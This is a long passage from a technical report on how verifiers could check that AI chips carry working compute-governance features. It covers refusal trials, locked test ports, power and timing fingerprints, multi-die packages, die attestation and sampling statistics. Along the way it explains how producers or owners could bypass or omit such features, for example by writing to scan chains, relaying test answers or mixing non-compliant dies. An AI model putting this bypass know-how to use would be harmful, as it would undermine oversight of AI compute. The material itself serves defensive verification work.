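Refusal trials would also work for other features. Baker and colleagues mention chips that regularly send out records of their work and lose some functions if no confirmation arrives in time. Testers could withhold the confirmation and check whether the chip loses those functions. Shavit cites the firmware with which Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. Testers could check a limit like that by running mining software and measuring its speed.

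If a chip has ten thousand redundant blocks and testers withhold every license, a single working block may be enough to spoil the results, so the chip could pass with 9,999 dead blocks. Testers therefore have to license all the blocks except one, check that the results go wrong, and repeat this for other blocks. Assuming each trial takes one second, testing every block would take a little under three hours. If 1% of the blocks are dead, 300 trials on randomly chosen blocks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If half are dead, which is closer to what someone would need to defeat Petrie's design, ten trials are enough for a 99.9% chance.

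The choice of programs limits what the trials can show about bypasses. Testers could ask a team of skilled programmers to get as much useful work as possible out of an unlicensed chip, and report the team's best speed. This would be useful if the rule allows bypasses that run below some share of normal performance. But the result is only a minimum for what a bypass can achieve, since a user with more time might find a faster one.

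Finally, a producer could store the answers in advance or have another device send them during the test. Unpredictable challenges, such as 128-bit random numbers, rule out stored answers because no device could hold a reply for each one.

Time limits help against relayed answers only when the helper is far away. A signal in a cable covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a verifier who allows one extra millisecond for the round trip excludes helpers more than 100 kilometers away. A helper 100 meters away adds only about a microsecond, which is too little to distinguish from normal variation in a signing circuit's speed. Baker and colleagues note that frequent, quickly answered queries may be impossible in data centers that have no connection to outside networks. The surest protection is for the verifier to test the sampled chip in a shielded room, using only the verifier's own test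 board and cables.

### Locked test ports

Producers usually lock the test ports before they sell a chip, because scan chains expose secrets. Pearce and colleagues describe an attack that recovers an encryption circuit's key from intermediate results on the scan chain, even though the key itself is not on it. Becker notes that, for security reasons, the random number generator he studied relied on self-test alone to check its function. This precaution against leaks made the deliberate change easier to hide.

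A verifier needs the test ports locked as much as the producer does. Scan access lets a tester write to storage elements as well as read them, so the owner of a chip with open ports could bypass the governance feature by setting the usage allowance to any value. The refusal trials should therefore include a check that the ports are locked on chips that customers have bought.

Locks also vary in strength. Pearce and colleagues describe the simplest one, which leaves the port's contacts unconnected inside the package, where someone who opens it can reach them. Fuses and passwords are better, but Pearce and colleagues say that an attacker with enough time and physical access can still get past them. *On Designing Secure and Robust Scan Chain for Protecting Obfuscated Logic* (2020) covers designs that scramble or block the scan chain, and it cites attacks on hidden logic that need no scan access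 at all.

One way to avoid the conflict is to inspect chips before the producer locks them. Many designs already open and close test ports in stages. According to a document in the repository of Open Se Cura, an open-source project that uses the OpenTitan security module, the hardware does not accept certain root secrets while test access is open. An inspector who tests chips at that point can load and read everything without risking those secrets.

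This requires inspectors at the test site, possibly in a foreign country, and time on expensive test machines. The evidence also covers only the circuitry. The producer sets fuses and loads firmware afterward, and either step could switch the feature off, so some chips would need a second test in their final state. The inspector also has to make sure the tested chips are the ones that leave the factory. OpenTitan uses secret codes to keep chips disabled while they travel between production stages. But according to the Open Se Cura repository, its protection of a chip's identity assumes that the foundry and the packager do not work together against it, which a verifier that distrusts the whole production chain can't assume.

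Another option, common in commercial chips, is to let authorized people unlock the ports later. Texas Instruments' *Secure Debug User Guide* describes unlocking with a certificate signed with the customer's key, which is required and has no effect if the fuses have permanently disabled the port. Silicon Labs uses a signed code that includes a random number from the chip, so a code made for one request does not work for another.

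Deciding who should hold the key is difficult. If the producer holds it, the verifier needs the producer's cooperation for every test. If the verifier holds it, customers will see the key as a back door, since anyone who stole it could read secrets from every chip of that model. Requiring signatures from both would reduce the risk, but either side could then block an inspection.

Existing designs do not always give an inspector test access to the part of a chip they would most want to examine. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, unlocking a chip that is already in production can reopen test access to the rest of the chip, but not to the Caliptra subsystem. Both are open only in the states used for initial testing and the state used for chips returned to the manufacturer.

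OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* describes a similar state for returned chips. Entering it requires an unlock code, and the hardware erases the owner's data before the ports open, which protects the owner's secrets. The change is permanent, so the verifier would probably have to buy the chip. OpenTitan also has a production state from which a chip can never enter the returned state. A producer who used it would leave inspectors with no scan access, so a rule that relies on this kind of inspection would have to forbid it.

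The producer could instead leave a small part of the test access open permanently. Microchip's *Secure Debug* describes a device that allows only boundary scan when locked. Intel's processors allow more. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *In-Field Scan* page, their owners can run scan tests on each processor core after the sale, and a test takes the core out of service for up to 200 milliseconds. Intel supplies the test patterns, and the owner loads them along with their hashes. The main result is only "pass", "fail" or "untested", which reveals very little about the chip's internal state.

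A governance block could have its own scan chain on the same principle, but with test patterns that the verifier writes. Otherwise the verifier would have to trust the producer's tests and its word that the chip passed them. Petrie's main design would suit this well. The block checks licenses with a public key and sends out its random number anyway, so reading its contents would reveal no long-term secret. Two of his alternative blocks store secrets that scan access would expose.

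The chain would have to be read-only, because anyone who can write to it can raise the allowance. Testers then couldn't load a state of their choice, and would have to reach each state by sending the block licenses and running programs. The chain would also have to extend to the logic that the block controls, or the test couldn't show that the two are connected. That logic handles the customer's data, so the producer would have to make the chip clear the data before every reading, and the verifier would have to check that it does.

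## Power, timing and electromagnetic fingerprints

A test response shows what a chip computed, but the chip also draws current, takes time and gives off weak electromagnetic fields while it computes. Two circuits that give the same answers usually differ slightly in all three. Code-breakers have long used these signals, called side channels, to work out the secret keys inside chips. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) adapted the technique to check whether chips are authentic. The inspector measures a few chips from a batch, then takes them apart to confirm that their circuitry is right. The measurements from these chips form a fingerprint for that type of chip, with a range for normal variation. The inspector measures the remaining chips without taking them apart and flags any that fall outside the range.

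A verifier could use this method to learn something about thousands of chips while destroying only a few. It works only if a missing or altered feature changes the measurements by more than ordinary manufacturing variation does.

### Telling a change from normal variation

The chance differences between chips made from the same masks, which engineers call process variation, also affect how much power each chip draws on the same program. The simplest fingerprint test scores each chip by its distance from the known-good chips, relative to their spread:

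score = (chip's reading − average of the good chips) / standard deviation of the good chips

Suppose good chips draw 100 watts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 watts. The verifier flags every chip that draws less than about 95.3 watts, which includes 1% of good chips. If leaving out the governance feature saves 5 watts, altered chips average 95 watts and the test flags 57% of them. If it saves only half a watt, the test flags 1.9%, which is hardly better than picking chips at random.

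Measuring the same chip repeatedly averages out instrument noise but not process variation, because a chip's weak transistors affect every measurement. Measuring more chips helps only when the producer has altered a whole batch. With 400 chips from each of two batches, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.14 watts, so a half-watt gap would be easy to detect.

Another approach uses one part of a chip as the reference for another. In *Self-Referencing*, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues run inputs that keep one region of the chip busy and the rest quiet, and compare the currents of the regions. If an adder draws 10 milliamps and a subtractor 8, the subtractor draws 20% less. On a chip with stronger transistors the figures might be 12 and 9.6, which is still 20% less. An extra circuit in the subtractor would change that percentage on both chips. Random differences between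 transistors average out, and 50 switching gates were enough in the team's simulations. Gradual variation across the die does not cancel completely.

### Detection results

In tests on simulated power measurements, Agrawal and colleagues could detect Trojans 0.01% to 0.1% the size of the main circuit. In 2015, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* still gave this range as the typical limit for side-channel methods.

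The physical experiments below are mostly on reconfigurable chips (FPGAs).

| Work | Circuit | Change | Chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, simulation | 32-bit arithmetic unit | Under 0.01% of area | 500 good and 500 altered, all simulated | 0.9% false alarms, 5.9% missed |
| Du and colleagues, measurement | 32-bit processor | 0.08% of area | 10 FPGAs, 2 of them altered | Found both |
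| Senevirathne and Rezaei | Encryption circuit | Eight Trojans that leak keys | One FPGA per Trojan | 77% to 100% accuracy on inactive Trojans |
| Thummala and colleagues | Microcontroller | Altered firmware | One chip | 93.2% of altered traces found, 1% false alarms |

The measurement by Du and colleagues is the only one here that compares several physical chips, but the test was small. The team set the limits from eight good chips, then tested the two altered chips and two of those same eight, so a false alarm was almost impossible.

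The newer studies use machine learning. *PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) converts each power recording into its component frequencies and trains a neural network on the result. The network detected dormant Trojans with an average accuracy of 89.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It was most accurate on Trojans with counters that run all the time, because their regular switching produces sharp peaks at particular frequencies, and least accurate, at 77.3%, on a Trojan that only changed the leakage current.

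These figures overstate how well the method would detect unknown changes, because the researchers trained a separate network for each Trojan on labeled examples of that Trojan. All the recordings for a given Trojan also came from a single FPGA, so they contained no variation between chips. When the researchers added artificial variation, average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 80.4% at the highest level they tried.

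Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, trained a network only on normal recordings, so it needed no examples of tampering. But they altered the firmware, not the circuitry, and made both the normal and altered recordings on one chip in one session. Their 93.2% figure is therefore a share of recordings, not of chips, and it averages over very different cases. When they tested one alteration at a time, the network flagged at least 99.8% of recordings with an added delay loop, but only 53% when the firmware flipped a single bit in the output. It flagged none when the alteration was a hidden command, because the test program never used that command.

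### Methods without a known-good chip

Most electromagnetic methods need data from known-good chips or labeled examples (*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, 2026). Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) try to remove that requirement in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*. They record the emissions of an encryption circuit as it repeats the same task, cut the recordings into time windows of different lengths, and count how many statistical clusters describe the signal at each length. On a clean circuit, the count should change with the window length, because longer windows blend different phases of the work. A Trojan that runs all the time should keep the count steady.

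The two papers that describe this method report opposite effects on the count. In the January paper, the Trojan lowered it to about three across the middle range of window lengths. In the March paper, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels* (2026), a Trojan based on the same public template kept it near the maximum of ten. Both papers treat a steady count as the warning sign, but neither gives an error rate. The reversal suggests that the result depends heavily on how the researchers measure and model the signal.

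Methods that work without a reference look for signs of an added circuit, but the verifier needs to know whether a required one is missing. A chip that never had the governance feature would look normal in these tests. Security blocks that update a counter with every operation might even resemble a Trojan that is always on.

### Scaling up to an AI chip

One of Petrie's security blocks contains about 0.00005% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. On this chip, the 0.01% limit would be 8 million transistors, or 200 blocks. If the published limits carried over, a verifier measuring total power could not detect even a hundred missing blocks. All 10,000 blocks together contain 0.5% of the transistors, which is well within the published range.

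These limits probably do not carry over to AI chips. The processor that Du and colleagues measured has about 100,000 transistors, and Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding even smaller changes in chips with tens or hundreds of millions would require engineers to design the chips differently. Variation in power from the manufacturing process grows with a chip's total power, and an H100 can draw up to 700 watts. If the blocks used power in proportion to their transistors, all 10,000 blocks together would use 3.5 watts. If the power of good chips varied with a standard deviation of 5%, or 35 watts, a chip without any blocks would be only a tenth of a standard deviation below average. A test that falsely flags 1% of good chips would flag 1.3% of chips without any blocks.

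A verifier would need to measure about 1,800 chips from each of two batches for a 3.5-watt difference in average power to reach three standard errors. Even then, a slight difference in how the foundry processed the two batches could cause a gap of that size, and measuring more chips would not rule this out. The verifier would also have to hold the clock speed and voltage constant, since AI chips normally adjust both to stay under a power cap.

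### Measuring closer to the block

An electromagnetic probe can measure a small part of the chip at a time. Tahghigh and Salmani used a probe 1.5 millimeters wide, and a square of that width on an H100 holds about 220 million transistors. If the probe picked up signals only from that square, one block would make up about 0.02% of the transistors measured, which is just within the published limit. Real probes also pick up signals from outside the square, and Tahghigh and Salmani warn that the readings are sensitive to the probe's position.

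A probe helps much less if the producer leaves out every block, because the blocks are spread across the die. The square would then lack about 28 of them, or 0.5% of its transistors, the same share as for the whole chip. Comparing regions of the same chip has a similar weakness. An AI chip has many copies of the same compute unit, which are good references for one another, but a producer who leaves the feature out of every unit changes them all in the same way.

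Researchers have also tried other ways to measure chips at close range. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) applies machine learning to images of a chip's magnetic field. In *ChipletQuake* (2025), one region of an FPGA senses changes in the neighboring region through electrical impedance, the resistance to a changing current. A sensor like this can sit much closer than a probe, but on an AI chip, the producer being checked would also build the sensor.

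The verifier can often recover more of the signal by choosing what the chip does. It could leave the chip idle, send a license to one block, and measure the rise in power while the block checks the signature. Alternating between sending and not sending a license compares each chip with itself, so process variation cancels and only measurement noise remains. At the H100's average power per transistor, one block would draw about 0.35 milliwatts. If each reading had 0.1 watts of random noise, the difference would reach three standard errors after about three million readings, or 50 minutes at a thousand readings a second. If all 10,000 blocks checked licenses at once, the 3.5-watt rise would be obvious within a few readings.

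These figures assume that the idle chip is quiet, but the memory stacks alone may make it much noisier. The result would also prove less than a refusal trial, because a decoy block draws power too. It could still support the timing test for a single checker that responds for all the blocks.

Timing measurements avoid this scaling problem because each one concerns a single path through the logic. Testers raise the clock speed until the storage element at the end of the path captures a wrong value, which shows how long the signal took. *LASCA* (2020) combines such clock sweeps with machine learning, without relying on a known-good chip.

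Suppose the switch that a security block controls adds 10 picoseconds to a 500-picosecond path, and that paths vary by 25 picoseconds. The extra delay would be too small to detect on one path, but averaging over 1,000 guarded paths would shrink independent variation to less than 1 picosecond. Missing switches would then be easy to notice, once a comparison with unguarded paths had removed the variation common to the whole chip. But a switch that always lets signals through adds the same delay as one that a working block controls, so timing could show that the switches are present but not that they are connected to anything.

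### Screening chips against opened ones

Fingerprints are more useful for finding chips that differ from the opened ones than for finding the feature itself. A chip from a different mask set, or from a plant with a slightly different process, may differ in many circuits at once and so stand out far more than one with a few blocks missing. A verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Choose some chips at random and measure them on a fixed set of programs, at a fixed temperature, clock speed and voltage.
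2. Take those chips apart and compare them with the approved layout.
3. If they match, use their measurements to set the normal range.
4. Measure many more chips, and take apart some of those that fall outside the range.

Thummala and colleagues also propose using power measurements as a step between quick functional tests and slow laboratory analysis. They suggest letting 1% to 5% of good devices fail the power test, depending on how many the laboratory can examine. Even 1% is probably too many for AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, because a verifier who screened 100,000 chips would have 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would leave about ten, but in the earlier example with a 5-watt saving, the test would then flag only 11% of altered chips instead of 57%.

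The method also depends on the dismantled reference chips being correct. If every chip in the batch lacks the feature, all their fingerprints will agree, and only the dismantling can reveal the omission. If the imaging misses a change, such as a swap between two look-alike cells, the verifier will treat that change as normal. Once technicians have dismantled the reference chips, nobody can remeasure them to check whether a later shift in fingerprints came from the chips or from the measuring equipment. The verifier should therefore keep some intact chips that it measured at the same time, and remeasure them regularly.

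Legitimate changes also shift the range. Thummala and colleagues expect to retrain their network whenever the firmware, clock settings or supply voltage change, and perhaps after shifts in the manufacturing process. AI chips could therefore need a new range after each firmware update and a separate one for each speed and power grade. A new mask revision would require newly opened chips. For example, Nvidia's 2024 change to the Blackwell masks might have shifted the chip's fingerprint even if it did not change what the chip does.

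## Chips assembled from several dies

The H100 has a single processor die, so a verifier who has checked that die has checked almost all of the chip's logic. Nvidia's and AMD's newest AI chips divide their logic among several dies. For these chips, the verifier has to check each kind of die and how the dies depend on one another, because a license check on one die doesn't restrict another die that can work without the first.

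### How the packages are built

In most large AI chips, the dies sit on an **interposer**, a thin layer whose wires are much finer than those of a circuit board. Tiny solder contacts called microbumps connect each die to the interposer, whose wires carry signals between dies. The memory sits beside the processor in stacks of thin dies, with a logic die at the bottom of each stack.

Nvidia says its current design, Rubin, has two compute dies with 336 billion transistors. Each die is about as large as a mask can print, and a fast link joins the two. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, counts eight memory stacks and reports that Nvidia moved the circuits for outside connections into separate small dies. Nvidia says each stack has 12 memory dies. Each stack also has a logic die at the bottom, so a Rubin package has 104 dies in its memory alone.

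AMD launched its MI455X in July 2026. According to AMD's white paper, it has eight compute dies, two "fabric and cache" dies, two input-output (I/O) dies and 12 memory stacks, with 320 billion transistors in total. AMD places four compute dies on each fabric and cache die, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*, so the lower die acts as a base die. AMD joins them by hybrid bonding, which presses two very flat surfaces together until their copper pads fuse, without solder. The interposer connects the base dies to each other and to the I/O dies, and connects each base die to six memory stacks. Rubin's compute dies are not stacked this way, according to ServeTheHome.

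### Where the feature sits

If the designer puts the feature in every compute die, each die limits its own arithmetic, and the verifier can check all four claims (present, working, connected, not bypassed) on one die at a time. Petrie and Aarne also point out that the foundry prints the feature with the same masks as the rest of the die, which makes it harder to divert parts before the feature goes in.

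The drawback is that the verifier needs evidence about every compute die in the package. If one of the MI455X's eight compute dies lacked the feature, the owner would have an eighth of the chip's computing power without a license. The owner could easily use that die, because the chip can be divided at start-up into as many as eight partitions, each with one compute die and 54 gigabytes of memory.

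A feature in the I/O dies could block programs and data from entering the package. But in the MI455X the memory connects to the base dies, so the compute dies can keep working with whatever is already loaded. The link to the server's main processor carries up to 128 gigabytes a second in each direction, enough to fill the chip's 432 gigabytes of memory in under four seconds. The chip could then spend days running a language model that fits in its memory, with little more than text and short commands going in and out. A feature in the I/O dies would therefore control work that needs constant traffic between many chips, such as training a large model, better than work that fits on one chip. To control both, the designer would have to make the compute dies stop unless they regularly receive permission to continue.

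The base die may be the best place for the feature in AMD's design. The compute dies reach memory through it, and it also holds the cache they share. A feature in one base die could cut four compute dies off from memory, and the verifier would have to check two base dies instead of eight compute dies. Rubin has no base die, so this option does not exist there.

A separate security chip, such as a flexHEG guarantee processor, is easy to examine on its own. But it is useless if the compute dies can work without it, so the verifier still has to examine the compute dies. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020) raises two other objections to security chips. Traffic between the dies would have to pass through these chips, which would slow the whole system, and a trusted factory would have to make both the security chips and the interposer.

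The paper proposes putting the security circuits into the interposer. Ordinary interposers contain little but wires, but this one would have transistors to check traffic between untrusted dies. A trusted factory would make only the interposer, and a trusted packager would mount the other dies on it. Under a treaty, a neutral party could perhaps do both. But in the MI455X, the compute dies exchange data with their base die directly through the bonded surfaces. An interposer could block traffic between the compute dies and memory, but could not monitor data passing between a compute die and the cache beneath it.

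| Location | What depends on it | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every compute die | That die's own arithmetic | Connected, because everything is on one die | Present, because every die needs checking |
| Base die | Access to memory for the dies above it | Present, with two dies in the MI455X | Not bypassed, because of the bonded connections |
| I/O die | Traffic into and out of the package | Not bypassed, if all outside connections pass through it | Connected, because loaded work can continue |
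| Separate security chip | Only what the other dies are built to ask it | Present and working | Connected and not bypassed |
| Interposer | Traffic between dies that crosses it | Present, because the circuits are few | Not bypassed, if bonded dies exchange data directly |

### One package, several production runs

The MI455X's compute dies come from TSMC's 2-nanometer process, its base dies from a 3-nanometer process, and its memory from another company. A finished package is therefore a sample from several production runs, and the packager decides which dies go together.

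The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of dies. Suppose that AMD revises the masks for the compute, base and I/O dies once each, still has old dies in stock, and buys memory from three suppliers but uses only one supplier per package. A chip with one processor die would come in 2 × 3 = 6 forms. In the MI455X, either version could fill each of the eight compute positions, which gives 2^8 = 256 arrangements, and the base dies and I/O dies have four arrangements each. The total is 256 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 12,288. Even if only the number of each version matters and not its position, there are 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 combinations.

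A packager would probably match versions deliberately, so most of these combinations would never occur, but the verifier could confirm this only from the packager's records. If every compute die limits itself regardless of the other dies, the verifier has to approve only the nine versions of the parts. If a compute die relies on a permission signal from a base die, the verifier also has to know how each version of the compute die behaves with each version of the base die. An old compute die might, for example, treat a missing signal as permission.

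Mixed packages also affect how many dies inspectors should open. Suppose a producer puts one compute die without the feature into one in ten of its MI455X packages. Inspectors who take 15 packages and open one random compute die in each have a 17% chance of finding a die without the feature. If they open all eight compute dies in each package, the chance is 79%. They could get almost the same chance by opening one die in each of 120 packages, but they would destroy eight times as many packages.

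### Looking inside a sealed package

X-ray tomography combines X-ray pictures of a package, taken from many angles, into a three-dimensional image. The image shows the number and size of the dies and the positions of the microbumps and vertical wires. A verifier could compare it with the packaging drawings to spot a missing security chip or an extra die.

The transistors are far too small to see, so two dies with the same outline and contacts look alike even if their circuits differ. Detail also depends on how much of the package is in view. When a detector 4,000 pixels wide images an entire 80-millimeter package, each pixel covers about 20 micrometers. The operator has to zoom in on small regions to reach the sub-micrometer detail of the best laboratory machines.

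*Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) studies packages that use CoWoS, the TSMC interposer family that the MI455X also uses. It identifies the interposer's wiring layers as hard to resolve with X-rays, especially at production-line speed. Carmakers, for instance, may need to inspect all of about a million parts a year, which gives a single machine running day and night about 32 seconds per part. A verifier with a sample of a few hundred chips could spend hours on each. The paper also proposes changing designs to make them easier to inspect. A rule could likewise require the wires between a governance feature and the dies it controls to be wide enough and far enough apart for an X-ray machine to trace.

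*A Survey of Detection Methods for Die Attachment and Wire Bonding Defects* (2022) describes how acoustic microscopy works. A transducer turns an electrical pulse into ultrasound, a lens focuses it on the chip through a coupling medium, usually water, and the transducer turns the echoes back into a signal. Echoes come from places where density or stiffness changes, such as a gap under a die or an unexpected layer. The method could reveal a replaced die if the new bond was worse than the old one. At 100 megahertz, the wavelength in silicon is about 85 micrometers, so the method cannot show circuits or fine wiring.

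Both methods are useful for checking that the package has the expected parts in the expected places, and they usually leave the package fit for sale, but neither can confirm that a die contains a governance feature.

### Separating the dies

Technicians have to take the package apart to examine the circuitry. Once they have softened or dissolved the epoxy around the microbumps, they can heat the package to melt the solder and lift off the die. Large, thin dies crack easily, and each break may destroy some of the verifier's evidence.

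Hybrid bonds have no solder to melt, and the oxide around the copper pads bonds as well, so technicians would probably have to grind away one die to reach the other. They could still get evidence from both by thinning the four compute dies, photographing their transistors from the back, removing their wiring layer by layer, and then starting on the base die. This assumes that the compute dies lie face down, and any mistake could damage the base die as well. The compute dies' wiring would also obstruct infrared imaging of the base die, because it covers most of that die's surface.

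At the pace assumed earlier for a fast microscope, imaging one layer of the H100 would take 38 days. Rubin's two compute dies have about twice the area, so imaging one layer of both would take about 80 days, or longer if Rubin's finer features needed smaller pixels. Laboratories can divide the dies among themselves, but not the layers of a bonded stack in the same way.

Processes that deliver power from the back of the die, such as Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16, would also slow the work, because analysts would have to record the power wiring as they remove it and could ruin the next layer at each step. Factories using these processes also attach a supporting piece of silicon to the front of the die and usually mount the die the other way up, so a technician who opens the package from above reaches the signal wires first. A verifier could still compare every layer with the layout, but could no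 longer take the shortcut of photographing a single layer from the back. The 2- and 3-nanometer TSMC processes used for the MI455X and Rubin deliver power from the front.

### Testing through the stack

In a stack, only the bottom die connects to the package's contacts, so testers can't probe the dies above it directly. IEEE 1838, a standard from 2019, specifies how dies can pass test signals up and down the stack. Each die has a test port much like JTAG on the side that faces the outside connections, and another port for each die stacked on it. Storage elements around the edge of each die's logic let a tester test the die in isolation or test the wires between two dies.

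Suppose a base die contains the feature and sends a permission signal over a wire to a compute die. The tester loads a 0 at the base die's end of the wire, reads the value at the compute die's end, then repeats this with a 1. Testers can check many wires together by giving each one its own number and sending that number down the wire one bit at a time. Numbering 10,000 wires takes 14 bits, so 14 test patterns would expose any broken wire or any two wires that touch.

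These patterns show that the permission wire exists, but not that the compute die responds to it. They also test only the wires the producer describes, so they would miss an undeclared connection. The base die relays every response from the dies above it, so a dishonest producer could build one that generates the correct responses itself. The standard is voluntary, so a law or treaty would have to require it.

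Refusal trials, in which testers withhold a license and check that the chip stops, can fill part of the gap if run on each compute die separately. A program spread over all eight dies could hide a die that does not refuse, just as working security blocks can hide dead ones. On an MI455X, testers could use the eight-partition setting to run a program on one compute die at a time. They should also repeat the trials in the one-, two- and four-partition settings, since a feature could work in one setting and fail in another.

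### Dies that check one another

One way to limit substitution is for dies to prove their identity to each other. SPDM, an industry standard for authenticating devices, lets one component request attestation from another. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) explains that the two sides can also authenticate each other and set up an encrypted session. AMD's white paper lists SPDM support for the MI455X as a whole but does not describe its dies authenticating each other.

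Several papers propose ways to check the dies in an individual package. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) criticizes existing schemes for assuming that the company assembling the package is honest, and for exposing each die's secret signature to the other suppliers. Its scheme keeps the signatures hidden by checking them with multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads the checking over several dies so that no single one has to be trusted. *InterPUF* (2026) puts the check into the interposer, where tiny manufacturing differences in signal delay act as a fingerprint that is hard to copy. Its results come from a circuit description and simulations, not a manufactured chip.

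These schemes share the main weakness of attestation, because a producer that installs the keys can give a genuine one to a die without the feature. They are designed to stop counterfeiters and dishonest assemblers, and they help against the producer only if the verifier controls who gets a certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest this for whole data centers, to stop someone from mixing in chips that do not log their work. Each compliant chip would exchange data only with chips that presented a certificate signed by the verifier, and encryption would prevent another chip from taking over the connection. Dies could do the same, so that a compute die with the feature would not exchange data with a die that had no certificate. A package made entirely of non-compliant dies would still work.

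A die can also check its neighbors physically. In the *ChipletQuake* experiment on an FPGA, a trusted die switches small circuits on and off at chosen frequencies and measures how the voltage responds in the dies' shared power network. Changes in a neighbor or in the interposer alter the response. The verifier picks a random set of circuits, sensors and frequencies for each check, which makes it harder to replay old answers. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) cites a demonstration that even scratching the surface of a die changes this response. But the method needs measurements from a package known to be good.

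### Inspecting before or after assembly

Producers already have a strong reason to test dies before assembling them. If each of the MI455X's 12 main logic dies had a 99% chance of working, and nobody tested them first, about 11% of packages would contain at least one bad die. ServeTheHome describes AMD's approach as moving the risk from faulty dies to faulty bonds between dies. Before assembly, an inspector can use the producer's own probes on every die, including those that will later lie under others. The inspector can also take a die apart from either side without destroying the memory and other dies that would have shared its package.

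An inspection before assembly covers dies that may never reach a customer. The packager could use dies from another wafer, and many fuse settings and the firmware are added later. Checking finished packages avoids these problems, and a regulator can buy them on the open market without telling the producer which ones it will open. However, the dies in a finished package are harder to reach, and inspecting them destroys more parts and is more likely to miss something in a base die.

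The verifier can link the two stages by giving dies identities that it has recorded itself:

1. Inspectors take random dies from tested wafers and compare them with the approved layout.
2. They record a physical fingerprint of each remaining die, or watch the die generate its own key.
3. After assembly, they sample finished packages and check that every die is on their list.
4. They run refusal trials on each compute die and take a few packages apart.

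Fingerprints are the better choice against a producer who might copy keys, but the published schemes have not yet been proven in production chips. The procedure also requires inspectors at both the test site and the packaging plant.

If a verifier can check only one stage, it should check finished packages, since only they show what customers receive. An importing state will usually have to do this anyway, because it has no access to the assembly line. Opening a package is expensive, so the verifier should examine every compute die in each one it opens instead of spreading the same work over many more packages.

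## How many chips to sample, and what the result supports

Because opening a chip destroys it, the verifier needs to know how few chips it can test and still learn something about the rest. In the simplest plan, the verifier draws chips at random from a production run, tests each one, and accepts the run only if they all pass.

### The chance of drawing a bad chip

Suppose a run contains N chips, D of them violate the rule, and the verifier draws n. The detection probability is the chance that the sample includes at least one violating chip, assuming for now that the test never makes a mistake. The easiest way to calculate it is as 1 minus the chance that the sample misses all D violating chips.

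The first chip drawn is compliant with probability (N − D)/N. If it is, N − 1 chips remain, and N − D − 1 of them are compliant, so the second is also compliant with probability (N − D − 1)/(N − 1). Continuing to the last chip gives the exact result, which statisticians call the hypergeometric form:

detection probability = 1 − (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

With 2 bad chips in a box of 10, a sample of 3 misses both with probability 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 47%, and finds at least one 53% of the time.

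If the run is much larger than the sample, removing a few chips barely changes the mix. Each factor is then close to 1 − p, where p = D/N is the violating share:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^n

For the box of 10, the approximation gives 49% instead of 53%. It is always too low, so a verifier who relies on it tests slightly more chips than necessary.

The verifier needs to sample n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) chips, where C is the detection probability it wants and p is the fraction of the run that is bad. For 95% detection, the sample is 299 chips if 1% of the run is bad, 1,497 at 0.2%, and 2,995 at 0.1%. At that detection level, 3/p is a good rule of thumb because ln 0.05 is about −3.

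The size of the run has dropped out of the approximate formula, and the exact one confirms that it hardly matters. If 0.2% of the chips are bad, a 95% chance of finding one requires these samples:

| Chips in the run | Bad chips | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10 | 1,294 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 1,475 |
| 500,000 | 1,000 | 1,495 |
| 5 million | 10,000 | 1,497 |
| 50 million | 100,000 | 1,497 |

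*Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, by Wendelberger, contains tables calculated for Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in which the required sample also levels off as the inventory grows. US rules for the most sensitive category of material require 95% confidence of detecting a problem if 3% of items are defective. That takes 63 items out of 100, 99 out of 15,000, and still 99 out of 10 million. The 3% standard would be too loose for chips, since a run of 5 million could then contain almost 150,000 bad ones.

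But a rule is more likely to be about a number of chips than a share. If the verifier wants to catch 10,000 bad chips regardless of the size of the production run, their share is a tenth as large in a run ten times the size, and the sample has to grow to about 15,000. Shavit found the same effect when he calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check each year to catch a forbidden training run. For a training run of about 10^25 operations, they would have to check 771 chips if the owner had 100,000 and about 77,200 if the owner had 10 million.

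### A run of five million chips

Suppose a verifier wants to catch a producer that makes 10,000 non-compliant chips in a run of 5 million, or 0.2%. Petrie's security blocks are meant to prevent unauthorized use on about that scale. If the verifier draws 1,497 chips, three will be non-compliant on average, and there is a 5% chance that none will be.

If a chip costs $30,000 and the tests destroy the whole sample, the verifier loses about $45 million in chips, or 0.03% of the run's $150 billion value. Photographing a single layer of each sampled chip would add about $270 million, at the earlier estimate of $180,000 per layer.

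The verifier could instead fix the sampling rate, for example at the 1 in 1,000 devices that Aarne and Petrie propose. For 5 million chips, that means testing 5,000 devices, which would cost $150 million if the tests destroyed them all. The chance of finding at least one of the 10,000 bad chips would be more than 99.99%. With a fixed rate, the chance of detection depends on the number of bad chips, because each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being selected. Aarne and Petrie calculate a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and it would take a batch of about 3,000 to raise that to 95%.

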